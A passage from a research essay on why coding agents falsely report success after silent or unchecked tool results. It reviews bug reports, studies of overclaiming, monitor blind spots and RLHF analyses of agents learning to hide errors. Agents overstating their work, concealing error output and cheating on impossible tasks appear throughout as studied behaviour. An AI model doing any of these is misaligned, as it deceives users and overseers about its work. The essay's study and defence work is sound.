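A later fault on Windows removed the exit status as well. In *Agents unable to read terminal commands output*, a user of a version from May 2026 says that agents reported the problem when asked to test the terminal with `echo`, but in ordinary work they tended to ignore it or mention in passing that the terminal wasn't working. This fits the Rails case, although an agent that continues without an exit status doesn't necessarily believe that its commands worked.

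Some agents notice that output is missing but still assume that the command ran. In *Agent not able to see command output*, an agent wrote that its test command seemed to have run but it hadn't seen the output. It then opened a log file, as the user had taught it, but it did so immediately after starting a slow command, so the errors might not have been in the file yet.

*Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes the opposite fault. The harness kept reporting finished commands as "RUNNING" with no output, and the agent kept checking until the user cancelled it. The output was also empty in Cursor, but here the status gave the agent a reason to wait. This suggests that agents rely on the status to interpret an empty result, though the products and models also differed.

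### The Codex faults, and what bug reports leave out

OpenAI's Codex has had a similar problem. According to Theory Delta's *Error suppression patterns common in scripts will silently break your agent* (2026), issue 9091 in the project's bug tracker concerns versions between 0.36 and 0.72, in which every command returned exit status 0 with empty output and no error text. The local shell's configuration caused the fault, so it may have affected few people. Theory Delta's summary doesn't describe what the agent told its user. Its claim that the agent could not detect whether commands had succeeded is too strong, because the Cursor agents found a similar fault by running commands whose output they could predict.

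*Codex cannot get results from delayed handlers registerd with registerCliHandler*, a report by a user of the note-taking program Obsidian, describes a related fault. The user had Codex run one command repeatedly while varying how long the program took to answer. With a delay of about 15 milliseconds, the output arrived. At about 20 milliseconds, Codex began to receive an empty result with exit status 0, which indicates success, although the same command worked when run directly from a shell. A command could therefore work several times and then return nothing, without an error, because the computer was slightly slower.

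These reports show that the faults exist, and Cursor's staff confirmed several of them. In *[Windows] Agent terminal*, they say engineers were investigating one fault across several enterprise customers. But nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, so the reports don't show how often the faults occur.

These reports also can't show which reaction is more common. Users can report a fault when the agent tells them about it, but they have no reason to look for one when the agent announces success. The Rails user found out only because the terminal display showed a failure. Forum threads therefore probably underrepresent false successes.

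### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, using logs that developers had published. They counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent did. A model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

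Inaccurate self-reporting, which includes falsely claiming success and overstating what was covered, appeared in 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Its share grew over time while misalignment as a whole became less frequent, but the growth was not statistically significant in command-line or editor sessions when each was analyzed separately. Command-line sessions had a higher share than editor sessions (26.7% against 20.4%) and became more common in later months, so the overall rise may partly reflect a change in which tools people used.

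The paper describes only one case of inaccurate self-reporting in full, and it involves untested code. A developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was complete and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked a column. The agent said it had run checks, but they evidently didn't include adding an address. The paper's shorter examples include uploads and deployments that the agent wrongly reported as successful. Some could have involved a command that printed no output, but the descriptions are too brief to tell.

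The method is also likely to overlook cases of missing feedback. A developer who doesn't notice that a file never arrived won't object. The second pass discarded about 4,900 candidates in which an agent had allegedly not done something, because many logs don't show every tool call. The annotating model could not determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate reports that remained.

One result supports the idea that visible errors help. For malformed commands, which often produce an error immediately, 20% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended with the agent correcting itself, compared with 3% across all categories. The paper gives the 20% as a share of all malformed-command episodes, but that would mean about 94 self-corrections, and the whole study contains only about 45. Even as a share of resolved episodes, the figure is based on roughly 20 cases.

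### Claims that agents later admitted were wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined some of the same complaints more closely. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They then compared each claim with the session's records and could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category.

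| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an action, a number or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

Most of the overstated claims concern incomplete work (110) or situations the new code did not handle (71). In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

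The clearest case of missing feedback involved Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems. The agent filtered Biome's output to keep only the lines containing "Checked". The remaining text showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary when it has found problems, and the filter would have removed the lines describing them. As with the `pytest` commands piped into `tail`, the agent had hidden the evidence itself, but here it treated the remaining text as evidence of success.

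Two more cases are arguable because both agents had a real success message, but for something other than the intended effect. In one, a push to a code-hosting site succeeded but went to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about did not change. In the other, a health check passed, but for the version that was running before the agent's fix.

Cases where an agent misinterpreted silence would most naturally fall under misreported checks (21 claims) or intermediate results treated as proof (56). These two categories make up at most 23% of the 339 claims, so that is a rough upper limit for such cases. The true share is probably much lower, because the second category includes many agents that never tested the finished product.

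The 69.3% figure also depends on what users notice. Users will complain if their program still crashes, but they can easily miss a wrong file count or a doubtful explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those users report.

To avoid relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from other sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They also tested their automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its accuracy figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. An agent that promised "infinite scroll" and delivered a "Load more" button also counted as unfaithful. The paper doesn't divide the sampled claims into categories, so it doesn't show how many of the 162 reports contained a false success.

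The annotators accepted some unchecked inferences. In one session, an agent ran `npm install`, which installs a project's packages, and reported that it had generated the file `package-lock.json`. The file had been absent before and the command had succeeded, but the agent never checked that the file was there. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The 37.2% therefore excludes reports in which an agent reasonably relied on a command that ran without an error.

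### How much of a session reaches the summary

A user who reads only the agent's final message may be unable to spot an unsupported claim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final messages with logs of tool calls from 5,851 sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the message alone scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

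The 9.4% mostly reflects how short the messages are. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. A message with four claims about 59 actions could therefore score at most 6.8%, however honest it was. Leaving out routine file reads also does no harm. It does matter whether the message identifies the check that supports its main claim, but the percentage doesn't measure that. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) makes a more relevant comparison, between instructions written from a report alone and instructions written after restoring the missing facts.

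Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no supporting action, but their model judge was too generous to the agents. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person accepted 36%. They sensibly drew no conclusion from the judge's overall rate. They do describe three claims that the person rejected:

- An agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for text.
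- An agent reported pushing its changes, but the log ended with a command that displays the repository's status.
- An agent reported creating a pull request, but it had only inspected existing automated runs.

None of these cases involves a silent result, because the log contains no attempt at the action. The agent may have mistaken its plan for work it had done. Across the sessions, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the log. Some false reports of success may therefore have a cause unrelated to how agents read tool results.

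Claims of this kind seem to be uncommon in short tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on 14 agent setups that each completed 18 small coding runs. It counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, never mentioned a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Most setups had no such runs, but Gemini CLI had five and Claude Code had two.

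The table sorts the cases that the three studies of real sessions describe in enough detail to judge.

| Study | Cases | Missing feedback | Untested, incomplete or never attempted | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 15 | 1 clear, 2 arguable | 7 | 5 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

By this count, missing feedback explains between one and three of 19 cases, and untested or unfinished work explains 11. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their categories, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The three studies also overlap, since all of them use SWE-chat, a collection of public sessions recorded mostly in Claude Code, and one starts from another's annotations. Still, they give little support to the idea that misreading missing feedback is a leading cause of false reports, because far more often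 the agent had not asked for the feedback it needed.

### What monitoring records

Companies that run agents often keep traces, which record each operation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, calls the record of one operation a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what a span for a model call should contain and lists running a tool among the operations a span can describe. The conventions require an error type only if the operation ended in an error. If a monitor records tool calls the same way, a `cp` that copies nothing but returns normally leaves the same kind of span as one that copies the files.

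The text of the conversation is often missing too. The conventions make recording it, including tool results, optional because it may contain private information. With the default settings, an engineer reading the trace may be unable to tell whether a tool returned nothing or a full page of output. The standard is still changing, and a review of its releases by the database company Greptime (2026) lists a recent addition that lets companies record evaluations of an agent's work, though someone still has to do the evaluations.

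A span's start and end times can help detect some faults. The stale-directory fault in *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output* gave a running time of 0 milliseconds. A monitor could flag a test suite that apparently finished instantly, but this would not help with `cp`, which often finishes almost instantly even when it works.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines a silent failure as an unfinished task with no exception, error code or unusual delay, so detectors have to look beyond errors and timing. It finds that only some of the apparent skill of published detectors remains after comparison with simple baselines. In most of the failures in its data, the agent stopped before finishing the task. A detector could do well on such data by recognising runs that stop early, without being able to recognise a command that had no effect.

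Some monitors check which tools an agent used. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that extracts values from product datasheets. Its rules caught every silent failure the researchers planted, including 32 of 32 with GPT-5.1. But as the paper acknowledges, the planted failures removed exactly the tool calls the rules looked for. An agent still passes these rules if it makes all the expected calls but gets empty content back or reads the wrong datasheet.

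The detector in *Outcome Monitors* checks the content of tool results against known constraints, such as rules inferred from earlier results. It can catch an impossible value but not an empty result from `cp`, which breaks no constraint.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in the agent's report with the trajectory. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when given a one-line request. Both did far better than Advani's judges, but their task was easier because they only had to decide whether the record supported a claim. FaithDetector also flagged the claim about `package-lock.json` because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. A monitor that strict would catch some copies that silently failed, but it would also flag a great many that worked.

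| What the monitor examines | A `cp` that silently copied nothing | "All tests pass" when no tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Error status of each call | Misses it | Misses it |
| Which tools the agent used | Misses it | Catches it if a rule requires a test run |
| Tool results against known constraints | Misses it | Misses it |
| Final report against the trajectory | Catches it only by demanding confirmation | Usually catches it |

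None of these monitors inspects the destination folder, so they share the limitation of the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested on partial runs.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. The datasheet system searches the source document again for each value the agent quoted, but it raises a flag only if the search tool returns an error. If the search runs normally and doesn't find the value, the system treats the value as confirmed.

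## Whether training on outcomes rewards treating silence as success

False reports in real sessions seem to come more often from work the agent never tested than from tool results it misread. Training could encourage both habits. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the score is often an outcome reward, which depends on how the run ends and not on its individual steps. An agent that correctly assumes a command with no output succeeded therefore scores as well as one that checked.

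### What the grader can see

Suppose an agent has to install a configuration file, and `cp app.conf /etc/app/` fails without printing anything. A developer could score the run by using a hidden test that checks for the file, having a model judge the agent's report, or asking the user whether they are satisfied.

| What the agent does after the silent failure | Hidden test | Judge reading the report | User's immediate rating |
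|---|---|---|---|
| Says the file is in place | Fail | Probably a pass | Probably good |
| Says it ran the copy but didn't confirm it | Fail | Possibly a lower score | Possibly worse |
| Checks, finds the problem and repeats the copy | Pass | Pass | Good |

Of the three, only the hidden test reliably penalises an agent for wrongly assuming that silence means success. But the test doesn't score the agent's report, so an agent that admits its uncertainty scores no better than one that falsely claims success. The judge or the user may even score the false claim higher than the honest one.

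Giving the judge the whole trajectory helps only partly, because the judge can see that the agent never looked for the file but not whether the file arrived. A user might discover a week later that the file is missing, but by then the rating may already have been used in training.

### How an accurate test can discourage checking

An agent can learn not to check even when the hidden test is always right, if silent failures are rarer in training than in real use. By the rule given earlier, a check is worth making when q × r × V > c. In training, V is the reward for completing the task, and c is the amount by which a check reduces that reward, for example through a penalty for long runs.

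In a toy model with made-up numbers, 1% of silent commands in training have failed, checking a failed command leads to a repair half the time, success earns a reward of 1, and each check carries a penalty of 0.01. Checking then gains 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005 on average, which is less than the penalty, so training favours the agent that doesn't check. If 10% of silent commands fail in real use, checking gains 0.05, five times the penalty. Checking breaks even at a failure rate of 2%.

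The model makes several assumptions:

- The agent treats all silent commands alike. An agent that could tell risky commands from safe ones might learn to check only the risky ones.
- Each check lowers the reward by a fixed amount. If training puts no price on extra steps, checking pays even at a 1% failure rate.
- An unnoticed failure always ruins the task, and no later error reveals it.
- Repairs take no extra steps, and checks raise no false alarms.
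- Training finds whichever habit earns the higher average reward.

The last assumption is doubtful when the difference in reward is small. At a failure rate of 3%, checking would raise the average reward by a net of only 0.005. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 14,000 runs with each habit to tell which one scores better. Reinforcement learning doesn't run that comparison, but the other reasons that runs succeed or fail could easily obscure such a small difference. The agent might then keep the habit it started with.

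Training can also understate how bad a failure is. A run that leaves a file in the wrong folder and a run that deletes the user's only database may both score zero. If an unnoticed failure in real use is ten times as bad as a failed training task, a check is worth making even at a 1% failure rate.

None of this shows that real training works this way. Whether it does depends on how often silent commands fail in the training tasks and how much extra work it takes to check them.

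### Evaluators who can't see the error

People who score runs may misread silence too. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

In their formal setting, a run is a sequence of states, s, with a true value G(s). The evaluator doesn't see the states, only observations O(s), such as a log file. From these the evaluator forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), about how likely each possible sequence s′ is. The evaluator's estimate of the run's value is the average over these possibilities:

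G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability σ(β × [G_obs(1) − G_obs(2)]), where G_obs is how good a run looks. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximise G_obs instead of G.

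Lang and colleagues define two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification, by comparing an agent with a reference agent. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average G_obs are both higher than the reference agent's. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less but it achieves less true value, for instance because it spends effort proving that it did the work. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

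They prove that at least one of these must occur when each state produces a fixed observation and an agent that is optimal by G_obs but not by G is compared with one that is optimal by G but not by G_obs.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs run on graphics chips. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, so that a failed installation leaves no error in the log. The evaluator then can't tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, an untouched system is worth 0, and an evaluator who sees no error thinks there is a 20% chance that one was hidden (these numbers are mine, not the paper's). A visible failure then scores −5, but a hidden one scores −1. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its errors.

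This evaluator mistakes silence for a sign that the agent probably did nothing, not for success. In the other example, which is closer to the question here, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python package, and a successful installation prints nothing. An empty log can therefore mean that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. In a simulation where the evaluator was 90% confident that an empty log meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation, because an attempt might fail and print an error, while skipping it always left an empty log. When the evaluator was only 10% confident, the agent installed NumPy but produced a long log that the evaluator would have preferred not to read.

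The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that. A more practical remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes when the log is empty. With this information, the agent used the ordinary quiet installation in both NumPy simulations. It still hid its errors in one of the two CUDA simulations, because the evaluator's choices couldn't show whether a successful installation was worth less when the agent had suppressed error messages.

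The analysis explains how training could reward an agent for hiding errors, but not why an agent would believe an empty result. In the model, the agent sees the full state and knows what happened, and only the evaluator has incomplete information. The model also leaves out anything the agent says about its own work, which is how most false successes reach a user. The simulations used tiny environments with a simulated evaluator, not language models. This kind of training could explain why Claude Haiku discarded error text in the pyflow runs, but Haiku could also have been saving context or copying human programmers, as discussed earlier.

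### Tests that reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary pass-or-fail grading encourages models to state things they aren't sure of. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines are graded this way, including SWE-bench, where an agent passes if its change to a project's code passes the tests.

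The argument applies only partly to a coding agent. On SWE-bench, an agent never scores lower for submitting a doubtful change than for submitting nothing, so the scoring does reward carrying on after a silent command. But the tests don't cover the agent's report, so the scoring doesn't reward claiming success. The agent could add "I haven't confirmed that this works" and get the same score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An agent that is 93% sure its silent command worked should then report success, and one that is 60% sure should say that it hasn't confirmed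 the result.

Such a penalty would also change the toy model. If success is worth 1 and a false claim of success is worth −9, the difference is 10. At a 1% failure rate, checking now gains at least 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05, five times the value lost by checking. To apply the penalty, the grader would have to compare the agent's claim with the state of the machine, which the hidden tests alone don't do.

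This is an argument about what a model would do if it maximised its score, not experimental evidence that models learned to overclaim in this way.

### Agents that aim to look successful

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that bad incentives have already affected the agents people use. Greenblatt had mostly worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check, and found that the agents often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and speculates that it comes mainly from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. On this view, the agents have picked up a jumble of habits that scored well in training and aren't following a plan to deceive anyone.

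The most relevant habit here is a reluctance to test whether finished work runs from start to finish. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests went together with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid tests that might fail. This differs from the toy model, where the only reason to skip a check is that it takes time. Grading with a hidden test shouldn't create an incentive to avoid such tests, since the fault is there whether or not the agent finds it. But a judge who reads the transcript might create one, if a visible failed test makes the whole run look worse.

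In many of Greenblatt's examples, though, the agent doesn't seem to have been mistaken. One agent ran a script to set up some new machines, and the script printed errors. The agent reported that the task was done, but when Greenblatt later asked about the faulty machines, it knew that the script had failed. Agents also usually admitted that they hadn't followed all their instructions when asked directly. The question may have made them look again, so this doesn't prove that they knew earlier. Still, leaving out an error the agent has received is different from taking the absence of an error as a sign of success. These are also one person's impressions from unusually hard tasks, and they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behavior.

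Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured something similar with their benchmark, OverclaimBench. They asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. Each set fitted into the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. Each model did 20 runs per scenario, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

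An agent counted as having opened a file if it had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). The report was misleading in 622 of those (80.4%), which is more than half of all runs. In 409 of the misleading reports, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in the other 213 it didn't mention the unopened files. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

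The false claims mattered. Agents that claimed a complete review without having done one missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. (Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users had been warned.)

These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The researchers made the file sets large and spread out the evidence for each defect, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also mostly measured false reports rather than misread silence. An agent that never opened a file hasn't received an ambiguous result about it, and its context contains a record of the files it did open.

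There may be an exception when the agent delegates work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that report back to it. A subagent's summary is a tool result, and if it doesn't mention skipped files, the main agent may assume that the subagent read them all. In a separate experiment, requiring delegation led Claude models to open every file more often, but it also made the remaining incomplete reviews more likely to be misleading. We would expect this if the main agents trusted summaries that didn't mention any gaps. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5 says it can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But the experiment doesn't show what the main agents had been told, so it can't separate this mistake from ordinary overclaiming.

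Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, though they say they didn't test this. They offer two versions of the idea. In one, graders gave good scores to convincing reports of unfinished work, so the models learned to write them. In the other, the training tasks were easy enough that the models always did the work they reported, so claiming to have finished earned the same reward as finishing. The difference appeared only later, on more tedious tasks.

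*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A similar problem could arise with silent commands. If silent commands always work in training, an agent that carries on after silence will score exactly as well as one that has learned when silence is good evidence of success.

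### What happens when developers train on broken tools

The most direct test of whether reinforcement learning causes the behaviour would be to compare the same model before and after it. The nearest evidence comes from work on related behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, research by Højmark and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, sometimes at the expense of honesty. That supports the general mechanism but doesn't concern how agents interpret silence. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models detected fewer faults than the related models they were paired with is even weaker evidence, because the paired models differ in more than their reinforcement learning.

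In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI says models can learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its previous reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return error codes, or left out something the model needed, such as an image the user was asking about.

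The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive in its tests of these situations. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the tests may have changed between the two documents. All the GPT-5 figures are for the versions that reason before answering.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
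| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible answer format | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | not separated | not separated | 34.3% | 88.8% |

The drop from o3 to GPT-5 is large, as one would expect if rewarding honest admissions works. But GPT-5 is a different model, so the new rewards may not explain the whole drop. The tests also closely resemble the situations GPT-5 trained on.

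GPT-5.2 then did much worse with missing images. OpenAI found that this was partly because prompts included instructions such as "Only output an integer", which didn't allow the model to say that the image was missing. This can't explain why the rate also rose from 34% to 54% when the format was flexible. OpenAI considers some of the increase on coding tasks arguably harmless. When the task didn't match the code it had been given, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers a good-faith attempt.

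In the GPT-5.2 tests, the broken browsing tool returned an error on every call, so these were signalled failures, and the rate for them barely changed. The rate went up for missing images, which come with no error message. This loosely resembles the gap Sethi and Kraishan found between signalled and unsignalled failures, although a model asked about an image can tell that there isn't one. None of these tests includes an action that fails and returns nothing.

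Later documents show that the laboratories still consider the problem unsolved. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI repeated its deception tests and added a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, a possible side effect of making models more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model checks its work, but as part of a general product description, not as a test result. According to Smyth and colleagues, the card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviour seen in coding, and Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to.

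The training on impossible tasks also doesn't seem to have carried over fully to tasks that are possible but tedious. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports after 94% of their incomplete reviews. Without a version of GPT-5.6 trained without these tasks, nobody can say how much worse the figure would have been.

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without training on tool failures. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example runs, without rewards. They collected more than 50,000 runs. About 80% contained a failure, such as a timeout or a garbled response, followed by a good recovery written by GPT-5. When the trained model hit an error during use, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 known failures and followed the recovery listed for it.

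The researchers measured how often an agent invented a success after a failure. They also tested PALADIN with the lookup switched off and models trained only on successful runs. The table shows their scores, converted so that lower is better.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without the lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 71% | 32% | 35% | 17% |
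| Qwen 14B | 43% | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| AM-Thinking | 40% | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 82% | 35% | 43% | 19% |

The models trained on successful runs did better than the untrained ones in all four cases, and in three of four on a second benchmark. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that seeing only successes teaches models to assume success, because the trained models should then have done worse. However, they may have done better because the untrained models weren't used to the tools, and reinforcement learning could have a different effect from the imitation tested here.

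Training on failures added surprisingly little. In three of four cases, PALADIN without the lookup invented successes more often than the models trained only on successful runs. Most of its advantage on this measure seems to come from the lookup, which needs an error to search for and so can't help when a `cp` fails silently. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the same model's standard for a proper recovery shaped both the training and the scores.

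### Explanations that don't involve rewards

Agents might treat silence as success even without reinforcement learning. The text that models first learn from contains many shell scripts and tutorials that run one command after another without a check in between. Writers usually publish the commands that worked, so a silent command in this text has nearly always succeeded. A model that learned to continue such text would carry on after silence too. Kalai and colleagues lend some support to this explanation. They also show that a model trained only to predict text will make false statements when it can't tell true ones from false ones, even if all of its training text is true. An empty tool result can leave a model similarly unable to tell whether its action succeeded.

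The wording of the harness may also matter. SWE-agent used to tell the model that a silent command "ran successfully". *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with deliberately broken tools, using the default prompt of smolagents, a framework for building agents. The prompt says "Don't give up!" and tells the agent to solve the task rather than give directions for solving it. The researchers found nothing else in the prompt that might push an agent towards deception, and they consider the "Don't give up!" line standard practice. They may be right, but prompts that pressed for an answer increased fabrication in Sethi and colleagues' tests. Developers can change a prompt without retraining the model, so this explanation is much easier to test than the others.

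Finally, the agent may not know enough. An agent that doesn't know what `dirname` does with an empty string has no reason to distrust the silence that follows. If this were the main cause, more capable models should make the mistake less often. In OverclaimBench, more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead the user after an incomplete review. This suggests that capability alone doesn't fix false reporting. But capability may matter more for interpreting a silent command, because that takes knowledge an agent doesn't need to say which files it opened.

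These causes can also work together. A model might pick up the habit from human text, and reinforcement learning might not remove it because silent failures were too rare in training to make checking worthwhile. Researchers could separate the causes by running the `cp` test proposed earlier on one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness. If the model already treats silence as success beforehand, human text is enough to explain the habit. They could then train two copies on the same tasks, with 1% of silent commands failing for one copy and 10% for the other. If the toy model is right, only the second copy should learn to check. Training a third copy with scores from a judge that reads its reports, rather than from a hidden test, would show whether a grader that can't see the machine makes the agent's claims more confident without improving its work.

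## Status signals, prompts and postcondition checks as remedies

Developers who build on someone else's model can't change its training, but they can change what the harness returns, the instructions in the prompt, and the checks that run after an action.

### What the harness can report

The simplest change is to return the exit status and the absence of output as two separate facts, such as "exit status 0, no output". SWE-agent's message merged them into a claim of success, and Anthropic's sample code returns neither. If a command contains `2>/dev/null`, the harness can add a note that the command discarded its error messages.

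Some current harnesses come close to this. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to test how planning, the choice of tools and the handling of long histories affect coding agents. Its shell tool returns the exit status, standard output and standard error, and marks every non-zero status as an error. If a command runs too long, the tool kills it, returns any output printed so far and sets a timeout flag.

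This design still has gaps. The tool's description doesn't mention `pipefail`, so `pytest tests/ifds | tail -5` would presumably still return 0 when the folder is missing. The design also treats a search with no match as an error if the agent runs `grep` in the shell, but as a normal empty result if the agent uses the harness's own search tool.

Fan and colleagues compared 176 settings but kept these signals the same in all of them, so they didn't test whether the signals help. One comparison involved a related feature, an automatic code check that the harness runs whenever the agent changes a Python file with the editing tools. Removing those tools also removed the check. Without them, the largest Nemotron model solved more tasks on SWE-bench Verified (69.4% against 65.8%), while Mistral's model solved far fewer (45.4% against 68.6%). But the change removed seven tools at once and rewrote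 the instructions, so these results are weak evidence about the value of the check.

Turning on `pipefail` would close the first of these gaps, but it can make a harmless preview look like a failure. Agents often pipe output into `head`, which stops reading once it has enough lines, and the program still writing may then end with an error status. A harness could instead return the status of every program in the pipeline, which Bash stores in the `PIPESTATUS` variable. For the pyflow command, the harness would return 4 for `pytest` and 0 for `tail`. There seems to be no published test of either option.

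The same is true of notices that mark where a harness has cut the output. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether the size of the cut matters by setting one harness's limit to 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks. It found no effect, but the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody can tell whether any output reached the limit. The paper calls the result uninterpretable.

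Additional status signals help only if they are accurate. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three trials it ran to the end and had its full effect. In another run, a command reported as timed out after 3 seconds also finished its work. An agent relying on these reports might repeat an action that had already happened. After a hard kill, by contrast, the model received a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check, which is the right message whenever a command's outcome is unknown to the harness.

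A harness can also pass on an error without marking it as one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five harnesses with small models that run on a user's own machine. In 9 of the 15 runs where the harness pi left no files behind, the shell error "cd: too many arguments" appeared as ordinary tool output. The same happened in 9 of 32 such runs with OpenCode. `cd` returns a non-zero status in this situation, so a harness that flagged such statuses would have caught the error unless a later command in the same call succeeded.

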